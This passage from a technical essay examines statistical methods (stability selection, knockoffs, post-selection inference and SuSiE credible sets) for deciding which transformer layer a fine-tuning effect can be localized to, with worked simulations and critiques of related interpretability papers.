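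Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, feature subspace stability selection, builds such sets by starting with an empty set and adding one predictor at a time while the set's stability stays above the threshold. It repeats this along different random paths to find other sets. In data on 189 breast tumours, ordinary stability selection seldom selected any gene, but the researchers used their algorithm to find 50 different sets of genes. Some groups of three genes from these sets were nearly interchangeable because they differed only by highly correlated genes.

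One synthetic example used 100 observations of 82 predictors, twelve of which affected the outcome. Eight of the twelve had two near-copies each. The other four formed two pairs, and additional predictors were close to each pair's sum and difference. Every method used a threshold of 0.8.

| Method | Predictors selected | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Stability selection | 0 | 17.38 |
| Cluster stability selection | 8 | 9.20 |
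| Feature subspace stability selection | 12 | 0.32 |

This striking comparison was made under conditions that suit the new method. The signal's variance was more than 300 times the noise variance, compared with a quarter of the noise variance in the running example. The underlying selector was also an approximation to best-subset regression rather than the lasso. Best-subset regression looks for the best-fitting model with a limited number of predictors, so it tends not to include near-copies.

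Zhang and colleagues also ran a harder simulation with both selectors. With the lasso, all three stability methods had an average test error of 0.19, the same as the lasso alone. The methods mainly reduced false selections, from 4.5 on their continuous measure to between 0.9 and 1.1. The three methods probably performed alike because a lasso that admits many predictors can select several near-copies in the same half, so selections are divided less among them. For a study that already uses the lasso, the newer method may not select much better than the older ones, and its main advantage is that it lists the alternatives.

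The measure also gives high stability to layers near the selected ones. In the example with the vote split among layers 7 to 9, layer 10 has a stability of 0.82 even though no half selected it. At a threshold of 0.8, layers 6 to 10 would all count as acceptable answers. This makes sense for prediction, because any of them would predict nearly as well. For localization, the list shows which layers can't be distinguished with the data, and an analyst shouldn't read it as five separate findings.

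Any of these methods would change the conclusion that a result like Chaudhury's could support. "Layer 8 predicts the outcome" might become "some layer between 7 and 9 does", or "any one of layers 6 to 10 would serve, and the data are not enough to choose between them". With only 80 pairs, there is a good chance that no single layer would pass. A single-layer claim would then lose its support, but this would not be evidence that layer 8 is unimportant. A table of how often each of the sixteen layers was selected would let readers judge which description fits.

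### A stable choice can be wrong

Refitting on random halves of the data shows how much the selection of layers depends on which prompts were in the sample, but it can't reveal an error that every half shares.

Some of these errors come from the lasso itself. In Zhao and Yu's example, where an irrelevant predictor was largely a sum of two relevant ones, the lasso selected the irrelevant predictor first and kept it. With enough data, it would select that predictor in close to 100% of the halves.

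Meinshausen and Bühlmann address this with the randomized lasso, which multiplies each predictor's penalty by a random factor in every refit. In some refits the irrelevant predictor's penalty is large enough to keep it out, which lowers the share of refits that select it. They showed this in a simulation with two relevant predictors and a third that the ordinary lasso tended to select wrongly. They also proved that the method can find the right predictors without the irrepresentable condition. But the theorem assumes at least seven relevant predictors, so it doesn't cover a claim about one layer.

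Random penalties would probably make vote splitting between neighbouring layers worse. In the running example, the expected average products for layers 8 and 9 differ by only 5%, so a refit that doubled layer 8's penalty and left layer 9's unchanged would almost always select layer 9.

A selection method can be highly stable because it misses the main effect every time. In Faletto and Bien's simulation, stability selection selected more consistent sets across datasets than the other methods at most model sizes, because it repeatedly left out the proxies for the most important variable.

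Other shared errors come from the data. If response length affects both the shift at layer 8 and the preference margin, the two would be correlated in almost any random half of the prompts. With a large enough sample, the lasso would select layer 8 nearly every time, even if the shift there had no effect on which response the model preferred.

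## Knockoffs: comparing each layer with a synthetic control

Stability selection can't detect an error that every random half of the data shares, partly because it includes no example of how an irrelevant layer would behave. Shuffling layer 9's values across prompts wouldn't provide one, because shuffling removes its correlation with layer 8. If only layer 8 matters, the real layer 9 will still predict the outcome much better than its shuffled copy, so the comparison will make layer 9 look relevant.

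Barber and Candès (2014), in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs*, proposed a better control than shuffled copies of the predictors. A knockoff is a synthetic copy of a predictor that has the same correlations with the other predictors but no link to the outcome once the real predictors are known. The method aims to limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of selected predictors that are irrelevant (counted as zero when the method selects nothing). One of their simulations had 100 predictors, 30 of them relevant, with pairwise correlations of 0.3 and a target rate of 20%. The false discovery rate was 45.61% with shuffled copies and 12.29% with knockoffs.

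### Building a knockoff

Let x be the list of sixteen standardized shift lengths for one prompt, and x̃ the list of their knockoffs. Knockoffs must satisfy the swap property, which means that if the analyst exchanges any set of layers with their knockoffs, the joint distribution of all 32 numbers stays the same. Layer 9's knockoff must therefore have the same correlation with layer 8 as layer 9 has. The analyst must also generate the knockoffs without using the outcome.

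For normally distributed predictors there is a simple recipe. Let Σ be the correlation matrix of the layers, Θ its inverse, and D a diagonal matrix with entries s_1 to s_16. The knockoffs have correlation matrix Σ among themselves, and their correlations with the real layers are

Σ − D

Only the diagonal differs from Σ, so the correlation between layer j and its own knockoff is 1 − s_j. To generate the knockoffs, the analyst draws x̃ from a normal distribution with mean x − DΘx and covariance 2D − DΘD. A larger s_j makes the knockoff less like the original, so a relevant layer is easier to tell from its control.

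Barber and Candès's original version treats the measured predictors as fixed numbers and builds knockoffs that match their sample correlations exactly. It assumes that the outcome is a linear function of the predictors plus normal noise. In its simplest form it needs at least twice as many observations as predictors, so Chaudhury's 80 pairs would be enough for sixteen layers. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) introduced model-X knockoffs, which let the outcome depend on the predictors in any way but require the analyst to know the predictors' joint distribution. That distribution is fairly easy to estimate for layers, because a researcher can run thousands of additional prompts through both models and measure the shifts without any preference labels.

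### From comparisons to a selection

The analyst then fits a lasso to all 32 predictors. If b_j is the coefficient of layer j and b̃_j that of its knockoff, a common way to compare them is

W_j = |b_j| − |b̃_j|

A large positive W_j is evidence that layer j is relevant. For an irrelevant layer, the swap property makes the two coefficients interchangeable, so W_j is as likely to be negative as positive. Candès and colleagues prove that, given the absolute values of all the W's, the signs for irrelevant predictors are independent coin flips.

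The coin flips give an estimate of the number of false selections. If three layers have W_j ≤ −t, then roughly three irrelevant layers probably have W_j ≥ t. The strict version of the method, knockoff+, selects every layer with W_j ≥ τ, where τ is the smallest positive t for which

(1 + number of layers with W_j ≤ −t) / (number of layers with W_j ≥ t) ≤ q

and q is the target false discovery rate. If no t satisfies this, the method selects nothing. The added 1 makes the guarantee exact in finite samples.

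Comparing each layer with its knockoff deals with the mistake that worried us most in earlier methods. In the running example, where only layer 8 matters, layer 9 correlates strongly with the outcome, but so does its knockoff, so layer 9 has no systematic advantage over its knockoff, however closely it follows layer 8.

### Ten layers or none

The added 1 also means that the method must select at least 1/q layers if it selects any. Even if no layer has a strongly negative W, selecting k layers gives a ratio of 1/k, which must be at most q.

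| Target false discovery rate | Fewest layers that knockoff+ can select |
|---|---|
| 5% | 20, which is impossible with sixteen layers |
| 10% | 10 |
| 20% | 5 |
| 50% | 2 |

At a target false discovery rate of 10%, knockoff+ could never support the claim that fine-tuning acted at layer 8 alone, even if layer 8 predicted the outcome perfectly across 80 million prompts. This is an example of what Luo, Fithian and Lei (2022) call the threshold phenomenon in *Improving knockoffs with conditional calibration*.

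If layer 8 is the only relevant layer, knockoff+ at 10% will almost always select nothing. It can select layers only if the ten with the largest |W| all have positive signs, and at least nine of those would be irrelevant. An irrelevant layer's sign is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the chance that nine are all positive is 1 in 512. The false discovery rate is then about 0.2% or less, well within the target, because the method hardly ever selects anything.

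Leaving out the added 1 gives the plain knockoff filter, which can select a single layer. But its guarantee is for a modified rate, the expected value of

false selections / (all selections + 1/q)

At q = 0.1, a method that always selected one layer, and always the wrong one, would score 1/11, or about 9%, and so meet the 10% target. If no layer is relevant, the plain filter still selects at least one whenever the W with the largest absolute value is positive, so it makes a false selection in at least half of samples.

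Barber and Candès saw a milder form of this problem in a simulation with the same pattern of correlations as the running example. They used 3,000 observations of 1,000 predictors, 30 of them relevant. When adjacent predictors had a correlation of 0.9, the plain filter's false discovery rate was 26.67%, above the 20% target. At the highest correlations, both versions typically selected fewer than five predictors, so the added 1 made a substantial difference.

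### Knockoffs that are nearly copies

A second limit comes from the correlations between layers. The covariance matrix 2D − DΘD can't have a negative entry on its diagonal, because those entries are variances. For layer j this means

2s_j − s_j² Θ_jj ≥ 0, so s_j ≤ 2/Θ_jj

For standardized predictors, Θ_jj is the variance inflation factor. With adjacent correlations of ρ = 0.95, it is 19.5 for every layer except the first and last. For these layers, s_j is therefore at most 0.1025, and each layer's correlation with its own knockoff is at least 0.90.

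Even a correlation of 0.90 is optimistic if all the layers need useful knockoffs. If s_8 takes its maximum value, the variance term for layer 8 becomes zero. Every covariance in the same row must then be zero, which forces s_7 and s_9 to be zero. The knockoffs of layers 7 and 9 would be exact copies of the originals, so the method could never select those layers. Giving all sixteen layers the same s, a standard choice, limits s to about 0.05, so each layer has a correlation of about 0.95 with its knockoff.

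We can see how this affects power by comparing layer 8 with its knockoff on their average products with the outcome, another comparison that Barber and Candès allow. The calculation is the same as for two neighbouring layers. With 80 prompts, the knockoff scores higher than the real layer 8 in about 16% of samples at the best possible s_8, and in about 24% with equal s. An irrelevant layer scores lower than its knockoff in 50% of samples, so one comparison is only modest evidence of whether a layer is relevant.

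Luo and colleagues call it "whiteout" when the knockoffs are so similar to the originals that even strong predictors get noisy signs. With more prompts, the relevant layer would score higher than its knockoff more reliably, but the minimum of ten selections wouldn't change.

### Ways to test a single layer

Some knockoff variants can select just one layer. Luo and colleagues add a fallback test for each predictor that the knockoff filter leaves out, and set its cutoff using the part of the permitted false discovery rate that the filter has not used. The resulting method has no minimum number of selections and never selects fewer predictors than ordinary knockoffs. They found large gains when few predictors were relevant, but only limited gains in some settings where good knockoffs were impossible to construct.

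Another approach uses several knockoffs per layer. With only one, an irrelevant layer beats its knockoff half the time, so beating it is weak evidence that a layer is relevant. *Summary Statistics Knockoffs Inference with Family-wise Error Rate Control* (2023) considers a stricter goal, limiting the chance of any false selection. With one knockoff per layer, the standard rule for this goal selects nothing if the limit is below 50%. A randomized rule can select something, but its power is at most twice the limit, or 10% for a limit of 5%.

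With 19 copies, an irrelevant layer would outrank all of them only 5% of the time. However, the copies must also have the right correlations with one another, which makes each of them more like the original. In the running example, the lowest possible correlation between layer 8 and each copy rises from 0.90 with one copy to about 0.95 with 19.

For a claim about one layer chosen in advance, the conditional randomization test of Candès and colleagues is more natural. The analyst computes some measure of layer 8's importance, such as its lasso coefficient. The analyst then replaces layer 8's values with random draws from their distribution given the other fifteen layers, recomputes the measure, and repeats this K times. The p-value is

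(1 + number of draws with at least as large a value) / (K + 1)

In Candès and colleagues' comparison on 600 predictors, the test took about three years of serial computing time, compared with six hours for knockoffs. With sixteen layers it would take little computing time, but the data would still limit what it could detect. In the running example at ρ = 0.95, a two-sided test at the 5% level would detect layer 8 in only about 15% of samples. If the analyst picked layer 8 because a lasso had selected it from the same data, the p-value would also need a correction for that choice.

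### What counts as an irrelevant layer

All these methods test the same hypothesis. Candès and colleagues call a predictor null if the outcome is independent of it given all the other predictors. A null layer adds no information about the outcome beyond what the other layers provide. This definition is sensible for many scientific problems but poorly suited to a stack of layers.

Suppose a researcher records the tuned model's complete states, at every token and every layer, and asks which layers are relevant to the preference margin. The states after layer 16 determine every next-token probability, and therefore the margin. Once they are known, the states after the fifteen earlier layers add no information about the margin, so all fifteen layers are null. This is true even if tuning changed only the weights of layer 3 and undoing that change would remove the new behaviour.

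Layer 16 is also null. Its output is a fixed function of the states after layer 15, so those states already determine the margin. Every layer is therefore null, and the correct answer to the statistical question is the empty set, whatever tuning did. In a similar small example from Candès and colleagues, the outcome depends on x_1 + x_2 and a third predictor equals x_1 − x_2 exactly. Any two of the three predictors determine the other, so all three are null.

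They treat such exact relationships as a technicality that a little noise would remove, which is reasonable in genetics. But a transformer works through exact relationships between layers. The knockoff construction also fails here, because if the other predictors determine a layer exactly, the swap property forces its knockoff to be an identical copy.

Chaudhury's regression used shift lengths instead of complete states, so the argument doesn't apply directly. The length at layer 16 doesn't determine the margin, so the length at layer 8 may add information, depending on what the lengths leave out. Suppose again that tuning changed only layer 3, and that the margin depends on how far this change pushed the model in one particular direction. The lengths at layers 3 to 16 would each be a noisy measurement of that push. If their errors were independent, each of the fourteen lengths would improve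 the prediction, and all fourteen layers would count as relevant.

The same change at layer 3 can therefore yield no relevant layers when the analysis uses complete states and fourteen when it uses only their lengths. A perfect knockoff analysis with unlimited data would report both results correctly, but neither would identify layer 3 as the one that changed.

### Knockoffs for features inside one layer

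No study appears to have applied knockoffs to layer-by-layer activation shifts. In the closest interpretability work, *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied them to sparse autoencoder features within a single layer. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers often look for features that correspond to recognizable concepts.

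Enkhbayar ran Pythia-70M on 4,096 movie-review sentences that people had labelled positive or negative, and used an autoencoder with 32,768 features for layer 3. Enkhbayar kept the 512 features with the highest average activation, generated Gaussian knockoffs for them, and fitted a lasso-type classifier to predict the labels. At a target false discovery rate of 10%, knockoff+ selected 129 features. The minimum of ten selections was easy to meet because there were many candidates and many were relevant.

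The paper concludes that about 25% of the features it examined carry information about sentiment and 75% don't. The claim about the 75% doesn't follow, because knockoffs limit false selections but not missed ones, and two features that carry the same information can each keep the other from being selected. Enkhbayar's results suggest that the method missed some relevant features. Of the 512 values of W, 332 were positive, so at most 180 were negative. Irrelevant features should have about as many positive values as negative ones, so the excess of at least 152 positive values is a rough lower estimate of the number of relevant features. That would be about 30% of the 512, with a standard error of around four percentage points.

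The 10% guarantee is also less secure than the paper suggests. The paper describes the method as making no assumption of normality, but the knockoffs came from a normal approximation to the features' distribution. Autoencoder features are exactly zero on many inputs, and the feature with the third-largest W was active on only 5.2% of them. A normally distributed knockoff is almost never zero. The real features and their knockoffs therefore lack the swap property, so the proof of the guarantee doesn't apply.

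This may not matter much in practice. In simulations by Candès and colleagues on genetic data, where each predictor could only be 0, 1 or 2, approximate knockoffs that matched only the means and covariances still controlled the false discovery rate. Autoencoder features are a harder case. Enkhbayar could have tested them similarly by simulating outcomes from a known subset of the real features and counting false selections.

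Enkhbayar used a single random seed. Knockoffs are random, so another draw could produce a different list of features, and Enkhbayar doesn't report how much the list might change. It would have been easy to repeat the analysis with 100 draws and report how often each feature was selected.

The initial filter kept only 512 of the autoencoder's 32,768 features (1.6%). It didn't use the sentiment labels, so it does not invalidate the false discovery guarantee. But each test checks only whether a feature adds information to the other 511 that were kept, so a selected feature could be a proxy for one that the filter removed.

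Other evidence in the paper is weaker than it looks. Enkhbayar selected features for having a large W, so a gap between them and the rest was inevitable, but he presents the gap (an average W 5.4 times the average absolute W of the rest) as a strong separation between signal and noise. He measured the reported 77.4% accuracy on the training sentences, and the paper is inconsistent about whether the classifier used only the selected features or all 512 along with their knockoffs. Irrelevant features get negative values of W half the time by chance, yet Enkhbayar interprets strongly negative values as a sign of misleading features.

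Causal language is the most important problem for localization claims. Enkhbayar describes the selected features as "genuine computational patterns" but lists as a limitation that the method detects association, which need not imply causal importance. The outcome was a human label for each review rather than anything the model did, so a feature could help predict the label even if Pythia-70M never used that feature.

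Guo, Li and Chen (2026) explain in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that data on how a model behaves with its natural activations can't determine how it would respond if someone pushed the activations in a direction they never take. Two models could agree on every observed activation and still respond differently to the push. Guo and colleagues note that controlling selection errors, as Enkhbayar does, does not test the effect of an intervention.

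They also measured the discrepancy in practice, using autoencoders for GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They removed individual features and compared the effect on the output with two predictions. The prediction from the model's gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the activations, had the right sign in 91–97% of cases with a nonzero effect. The prediction from a regression of the output on the feature's activation had the right sign in only 17–35%.

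In one example, which they picked after the main analysis, they ranked features by an observational importance score and selected candidates with a standard method for controlling the false discovery rate. Removing the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability that Gemma-2-9B would complete "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish". Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised that probability from 0.349 to 0.403. The false discovery rate among associations can therefore be low even when the features are poorly ranked by causal effect.

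#### "Layer filters" that select inputs

*Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks* (Liao, Shi and Xie, 2026) proposes a "one layer filter" and a "multiple layers filter". Despite their names, both select input variables rather than layers. They feed the original variables and their knockoffs into a neural network with a lasso-type penalty on its weights, and find the largest penalty at which each weight remains nonzero. The one-layer filter scores an input by its weights into the first hidden layer, while the multiple-layers filter also uses weights in later layers.

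A researcher could enter the sixteen shift lengths into such a network to allow for nonlinear relationships with the outcome, which a lasso misses. But the hypothesis would still be that a layer adds no information about the outcome beyond the other layers, and the knockoffs would still be nearly identical to the real layers. Liao and colleagues' third filter trains the network many times and selects variables by vote, so the selection would at least depend less on a single random run.

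### Testing blocks of layers

When two layers are nearly interchangeable, an analyst can test whether the pair matters instead of testing each layer separately. Dai and Barber (2016) developed group knockoffs for this purpose in *The knockoff filter for FDR control in group-sparse and multitask regression*. The analyst divides the predictors into groups and tests whether the outcome is independent of each group given all the other groups. A false discovery is a selected group with no relevant member.

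The swap property only has to hold when whole groups are swapped. *Second-order group knockoffs with applications to GWAS* (2023) explains that only correlations between groups need to be preserved, which leaves more freedom in constructing the knockoffs. In the Gaussian recipe, D can have a full block of entries for each group instead of being diagonal. The limit on s_j becomes twice the variance of layer j that remains after accounting for the layers outside its group.

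The table applies this limit to layer 8 at ρ = 0.95 with 80 prompts.

| Block containing layer 8 | Lowest possible correlation with its knockoff | Chance that the knockoff beats layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8 alone | 0.90 | 16% |
| Layers 5 to 8 | 0.84 | 10% |
| Layers 7 to 9 | 0.80 | 8% |
| Layers 6 to 10 | 0.69 | 4% |

Grouping layers into blocks helps, but a relevant layer at the edge of a block gains less because its neighbour outside the block still closely matches it. This is why the block of layers 7 to 9 does better than the larger block of layers 5 to 8. *Powerful Knockoffs via Minimizing Reconstructability* (2020) notes that grouping generally won't remove all the dependence between predictors.

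Candès and colleagues clustered genetic markers by correlation in their analysis of Crohn's disease, but this method does not help in choosing blocks of layers here, just as it did not for stability selection. A researcher would have to choose the blocks on other grounds, before looking at the outcome.

Grouping also makes the minimum number of selections harder to meet. Sixteen layers form four blocks of four, but knockoff+ at 10% must select at least ten blocks or none. Even at 25%, it could select only all four blocks or none. The conditional randomization test avoids this problem because the analyst can redraw a whole block of layers given the rest and get a p-value for that block alone.

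In genetics, where there are far more groups, researchers can vary the resolution. In *Multi-resolution localization of causal variants across the genome*, Sesia, Katsevich and colleagues (2020) test progressively narrower segments to find out how precisely the data can locate an effect. A transformer equivalent would test halves of the network, then quarters, then pairs of layers. This approach would suit layers well, but it would need a test that works with only a few blocks.

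If a test selected the block of layers 7 to 9, the result would mean that the shift lengths in those layers together help predict the outcome when the lengths in the other thirteen are known. It would not show which of the three layers matters, or whether more than one does. *A Powerful and Precise Feature-level Filter using Group Knockoffs* (2024) offers an intermediate hypothesis by testing whether each predictor helps when the other groups are known, ignoring the rest of its own group. If only layer 8 mattered, layers 7 and 9 would also count as discoveries under this definition, because both carry information about layer 8 that the layers outside the block don't.

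Grouping layers into blocks does not fix the mismatch between conditional independence and the way a transformer works. With complete states, the block of layers 7 to 9 is null because the final states determine the output, and a block of layers 13 to 16 is null because the states after layer 12 determine everything that follows. The argument applies to every block except one containing all sixteen layers, and selecting that block would not show which layers changed.

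## Post-selection inference: testing a layer that the data chose

Stability selection and knockoffs change how an analyst selects layers. Post-selection inference starts after an ordinary lasso selects them, and provides tests and confidence intervals that stay valid even though the analyst uses the same data to select and test layers. Chaudhury would need such a test to justify calling layer 8's coefficient significant. Even if the coefficient passed, that would be weaker evidence about where fine-tuning changed the model than the word "significant" suggests.

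### Why an ordinary p-value is too small

A p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no effect. A layer's z-score is its estimated coefficient divided by the standard error. With no effect, a z-score would be at least 2.5 away from zero 1.2% of the time, so a layer with a z-score of 2.5 has an ordinary p-value of 0.012.

Now suppose the researcher reports a layer only if its z-score is beyond 2 in either direction. With no effect, this happens 4.55% of the time. Among the z-scores that get reported, the share at least as extreme as 2.5 is therefore

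0.0124 / 0.0455 = 0.27

*On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple Testing and Selective Inference* (Goeman and Solari, 2022) gives a general rule for a simple case of selection. If a researcher keeps a result only when its p-value is below some cutoff, dividing the p-value by the cutoff corrects for the selection. The corrected p-value is the right one for a reader who sees only reported results.

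The lasso also has a cutoff, since a layer can enter the model first only if its average product with the outcome exceeds λ in absolute value. But the lasso also compares layers with one another, so the correction is more complicated.

### The lasso's selection as a list of inequalities

In *Exact Post-Selection Inference, with Application to the Lasso*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2016) derived the correction for normal noise with known variance and a λ fixed in advance. They showed that the lasso selects a given set of predictors with given signs exactly when the outcomes satisfy a list of linear inequalities.

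The list is short when the lasso selects one layer. As before, let z_ℓ be the average product of layer ℓ's standardized shift with the outcome, and r_ℓ its correlation with layer 8. The lasso selects only layer 8, with a positive coefficient, when

z_8 > λ, and |z_ℓ − r_ℓ (z_8 − λ)| < λ for every other layer ℓ

Each z_ℓ is a weighted sum of the outcomes, so these conditions are linear. Now write z_ℓ = r_ℓ z_8 + e_ℓ, where e_ℓ is the part of z_ℓ that is independent of z_8. The second condition becomes

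|e_ℓ + r_ℓ λ| < λ

and z_8 has dropped out. Once the values of e_ℓ are fixed, the selection reveals only one thing about z_8, which is that it exceeds λ. The right reference distribution is therefore a normal curve with everything below λ cut off and the rest scaled up, called a truncated normal. If the lasso selects several layers, the same argument works, but the cutoffs depend on the rest of the data.

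The noise variance is easy to estimate in a study with 80 prompts and 16 layers. Lee and colleagues use the residuals from a least-squares regression on all the predictors.

### Intervals that can be extremely long

The analyst can condition on the selected layers and their signs, or on the layers alone. Conditioning on the layers alone generally gives narrower intervals but takes more computing, because k selected layers have 2^k possible sign patterns. The table shows the difference in the simple example with a cutoff of 2, with intervals for the z-score's true mean.

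| Observed z-score | Ordinary 95% interval | Correcting for a z-score beyond 2 in either direction | Correcting for a z-score above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 0.1 to 4.1 | −0.7 to 3.1 | −34.8 to 3.1 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 to 4.5 | −0.4 to 4.3 | −5.0 to 4.3 |
| 4.5 | 2.5 to 6.5 | 2.4 to 6.5 | 2.4 to 6.5 |

The correction hardly matters for a z-score of 4.5, but it matters a great deal for one just past the cutoff of 2. If the true mean were −30, a z-score above 2 would practically never occur, but any that did would almost certainly be just above 2. An observed value of 2.1 therefore can't rule out a mean of −30.

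Kivaranovic and Leeb (2019), in *On the length of post-model-selection confidence intervals conditional on polyhedral constraints*, proved that conditioning on the signs always gives intervals with infinite expected length. Most intervals can still be short, but in the far tail, the 99.9th percentile of length is at least roughly ten times the 99th.

They also state that conditioning on the selected model alone always gives a finite expected length when the model has one predictor. That seems to require a further condition when predictors are correlated. At a correlation of 0.95, layer 8 can be selected alone with a positive coefficient only if e_9 is between −1.95λ and 0.05λ, and with a negative coefficient only if e_9 is between −0.05λ and 1.95λ. Outside the overlap of these ranges, only one sign is possible, so the truncation is one-sided whether or not the analyst conditions on the sign.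 By their general result, the expected length is then infinite.

We can partly work out how close Chaudhury's result was to the cutoff. When the lasso selects one layer, |z_8| exceeds λ by the absolute value of the coefficient, which was 0.18. If each of the 80 pairs was one row, the standard error of z_8 is about 0.11σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Chaudhury doesn't report σ, but a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so σ could easily be several units. With σ = 10, |z_8| would be 0.16 standard errors past the cutoff, and the corrected p-value would be at least 0.23 for every λ that Chaudhury considered. With much less noise, the result could be significant.

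Lee and colleagues' correction is for a fixed λ. If λ was chosen by cross-validation, it also depends on the outcomes, and the inequalities above leave out that part of the selection.

### What the test is about

Even a tiny corrected p-value would not settle the main question. A regression coefficient describes a predictor's relationship with the outcome after adjusting for the other predictors in the model, so its meaning depends on which predictors those are. Taylor and Tibshirani (2016), in *Post-selection inference for ℓ1-penalized likelihood models*, anticipate a reader asking, "partial regression coefficient with respect to what?" Lee and colleagues' method adjusts for the other predictors that the lasso selected. If the lasso selected only layer 8, the method has no other predictors to adjust for and tests the slope of the outcome on layer 8 alone.

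In the running example at ρ = 0.95, layer 9 has no effect of its own, but a regression on layer 9 alone has a true slope of 0.475σ. With 80 prompts, the expected z-scores are about 4.5 for layer 8 alone and 4.2 for layer 9 alone. Even layer 16, eight layers away from layer 8, has an expected z-score of 2.8. A researcher whose lasso selected layer 9 would usually get a small p-value. That p-value would be correct, because the slope on layer 9 alone isn't zero, but it doesn't show whether layer 9 is the right layer.

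Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) make the same objection in *A simple new approach to variable selection in regression*, using two identical predictors as an example. Selective inference sometimes selects the wrong predictor and gives it a highly significant p-value, because the data determine its coefficient precisely within the wrong model.

The test also becomes easier to pass when the lasso discards more layers. If the lasso kept both layer 8 and layer 9, the test of layer 8 would adjust for layer 9, and the expected z-score would fall from 4.5 to about 1.4, even though the data are the same.

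Taylor and Tibshirani avoid this problem by assuming that the lasso has kept every relevant predictor, at least approximately. In their example with 463 men from a region with high rates of heart disease, they added 100 independent noise predictors to nine real ones. Ordinary p-values for the selected noise predictors were unrealistically small, while the corrected ones were appropriately large. The method works well there because independent noise has no true slope, whereas a layer next to the relevant one does have one. A researcher who uses the method to support a localization claim also has to assume that the discarded layers are irrelevant, which is most of what they need to prove.

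### Splitting the sample, debiasing and least squares

Sample splitting is the simplest valid alternative. The analyst selects layers using half of the prompts and tests them on the other half with ordinary p-values. This works with any selection method, including cross-validation or looking at plots, as long as selection doesn't use the second half. Splitting makes the estimates less precise. When Lee and colleagues compared methods on diabetes data, splitting gave intervals about 1.4 times as wide as the ordinary ones, while their own method gave intervals close to the ordinary ones for the strong effects. One of the four predictors that the lasso selected, a blood measurement, was significant by the ordinary interval but not by any of the valid methods.

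However, splitting the data doesn't change what is tested. If a lasso fitted to half of the running example's prompts selected layer 9, the test on the other 40 would still be significant in more than 80% of samples.

The debiased lasso has a different target. It estimates each predictor's coefficient in the full model, including predictors that the lasso set to zero. It corrects the lasso's estimates for shrinkage using the remaining errors:

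b = β̂ + M Xᵀ(y − Xβ̂) / n

Here β̂ is the list of lasso coefficients, X is the table of predictors, y is the list of outcomes, and M is an approximate inverse of the predictors' correlation matrix. Statisticians developed the method for problems with more predictors than observations, where no exact inverse exists. Lee and colleagues note that inference about the true coefficients requires assumptions about sparsity and the correctness of the linear model.

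With 80 prompts and sixteen layers, an exact inverse exists. Using it as M cancels the lasso coefficients out of the formula and leaves ordinary least squares on all sixteen layers.

Least squares tests whether layer 8 adds anything once the other fifteen layers are in the model, which is much closer to a question about location. But variance inflation makes the estimate imprecise. Here is how the tests compare in the running example at ρ = 0.95.

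| Method | What it tests | Expected z-score for layer 8 | Expected z-score for layer 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer regression, 80 prompts | Slope on that layer alone | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| One-layer regression after splitting, 40 prompts | Slope on that layer alone | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Least squares on all sixteen layers, 80 prompts | Slope given the other fifteen layers | 1.0 | 0 |

A researcher can detect this signal clearly without being able to tell which layer it comes from. Even regressing the outcome on the average of the standardized shifts over all sixteen layers would give an expected z-score of 4.1, nearly as high as for layer 8.

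Least squares also needs no correction for selection if the researcher reports all sixteen coefficients, though it does need one for running sixteen tests. Goeman and Solari argue that testing every hypothesis is better in general, because for any method that selects hypotheses and then conditions on the selection, another method tests the whole original collection and rejects at least as many. In the running example, a plain correction for sixteen one-layer tests requires a z-score of about 3.0. Layer 8 would reach it in more than 90% of samples, and layer 9 in nearly 90%.

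### Testing blocks of layers

*Selective Inference for Group-Sparse Linear Models* (Yang, Barber and colleagues, 2016) extends Lee and colleagues' approach to groups of predictors. The method measures how much of the outcome a selected group explains beyond the other selected groups. It compares this with a truncated chi distribution, the counterpart of the truncated normal for several predictors. It also gives a lower confidence bound for the size of the group's effect.

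Here too, the target of the test depends on the selection. If the procedure selected only the block of layers 7 to 9, the test would check whether that block is related to the outcome, and almost any other block would also pass. The alternative is to test a block given all the layers outside it. The table shows how often this test would detect the effect of layer 8 at the 5% level, with 80 prompts and a known noise variance.

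| Block | Chance of detecting the effect |
|---|---|
| Layer 8 alone | 17% |
| Layers 7 to 9 | 20% |
| Layers 6 to 10 | 23% |
| Layers 3 to 13 | 31% |
| All sixteen layers | 82% |

Wider blocks help surprisingly little because, as with group knockoffs, the neighbours just outside the block limit the gain, and a wider block also adds coefficients that have no effect. Only the test of all sixteen layers has a good chance of detecting an effect, and it can't show which layers the effect is in.

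### Sets of layers that the data can't tell apart

Geneticists face a similar problem in fine-mapping, the search for the particular DNA variants that affect a trait. Nearby variants tend to be inherited together, so their values are highly correlated. In *Controlled Discovery and Localization of Signals via Bayesian Linear Programming*, Spector and Janson (2022) analysed a dataset in which more than 40% of variants had a correlation of at least 0.99 with a nearby one. In simulations for *Dissection of a Complex Disease Susceptibility Region*, choosing the lasso's penalty by cross-validation led to very high false discovery rates.

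SuSiE, a method from Wang and colleagues, reports credible sets. A 95% credible set is a set of predictors that contains at least one relevant predictor with probability 95% or more, given the data and the model's assumptions. Unlike a lasso, SuSiE can therefore express a conclusion such as "either layer 8 or layer 9 matters, and we can't tell which".

The simplest version assumes that exactly one predictor matters. Suppose that every layer is equally likely to be that one beforehand, and that its coefficient has a normal prior distribution with mean 0 and variance σ_0². For standardized predictors, the probability that layer j is the relevant one is then proportional to

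exp(½ κ t_j²), where κ = σ_0² / (σ_0² + σ²/n)

and t_j is layer j's z-score in a regression on that layer alone, with σ known. The analyst divides these numbers by their total to get probabilities, sorts the layers from most to least probable, and adds them to the set until the total reaches 95%.

In the running example at ρ = 0.95, if σ_0 is 0.5σ and every z-score equals its expected value, layer 8 has a probability of 41%, layers 7 and 9 have 16% each, and layers 6 and 10 have 7% each. The table shows how the credible set shrinks as the number of prompts grows.

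| Prompts | 95% credible set |
|---|---|
| 80 | Layers 4 to 12 |
| 200 | Layers 7 to 9 |
| 400 | Layer 8 |

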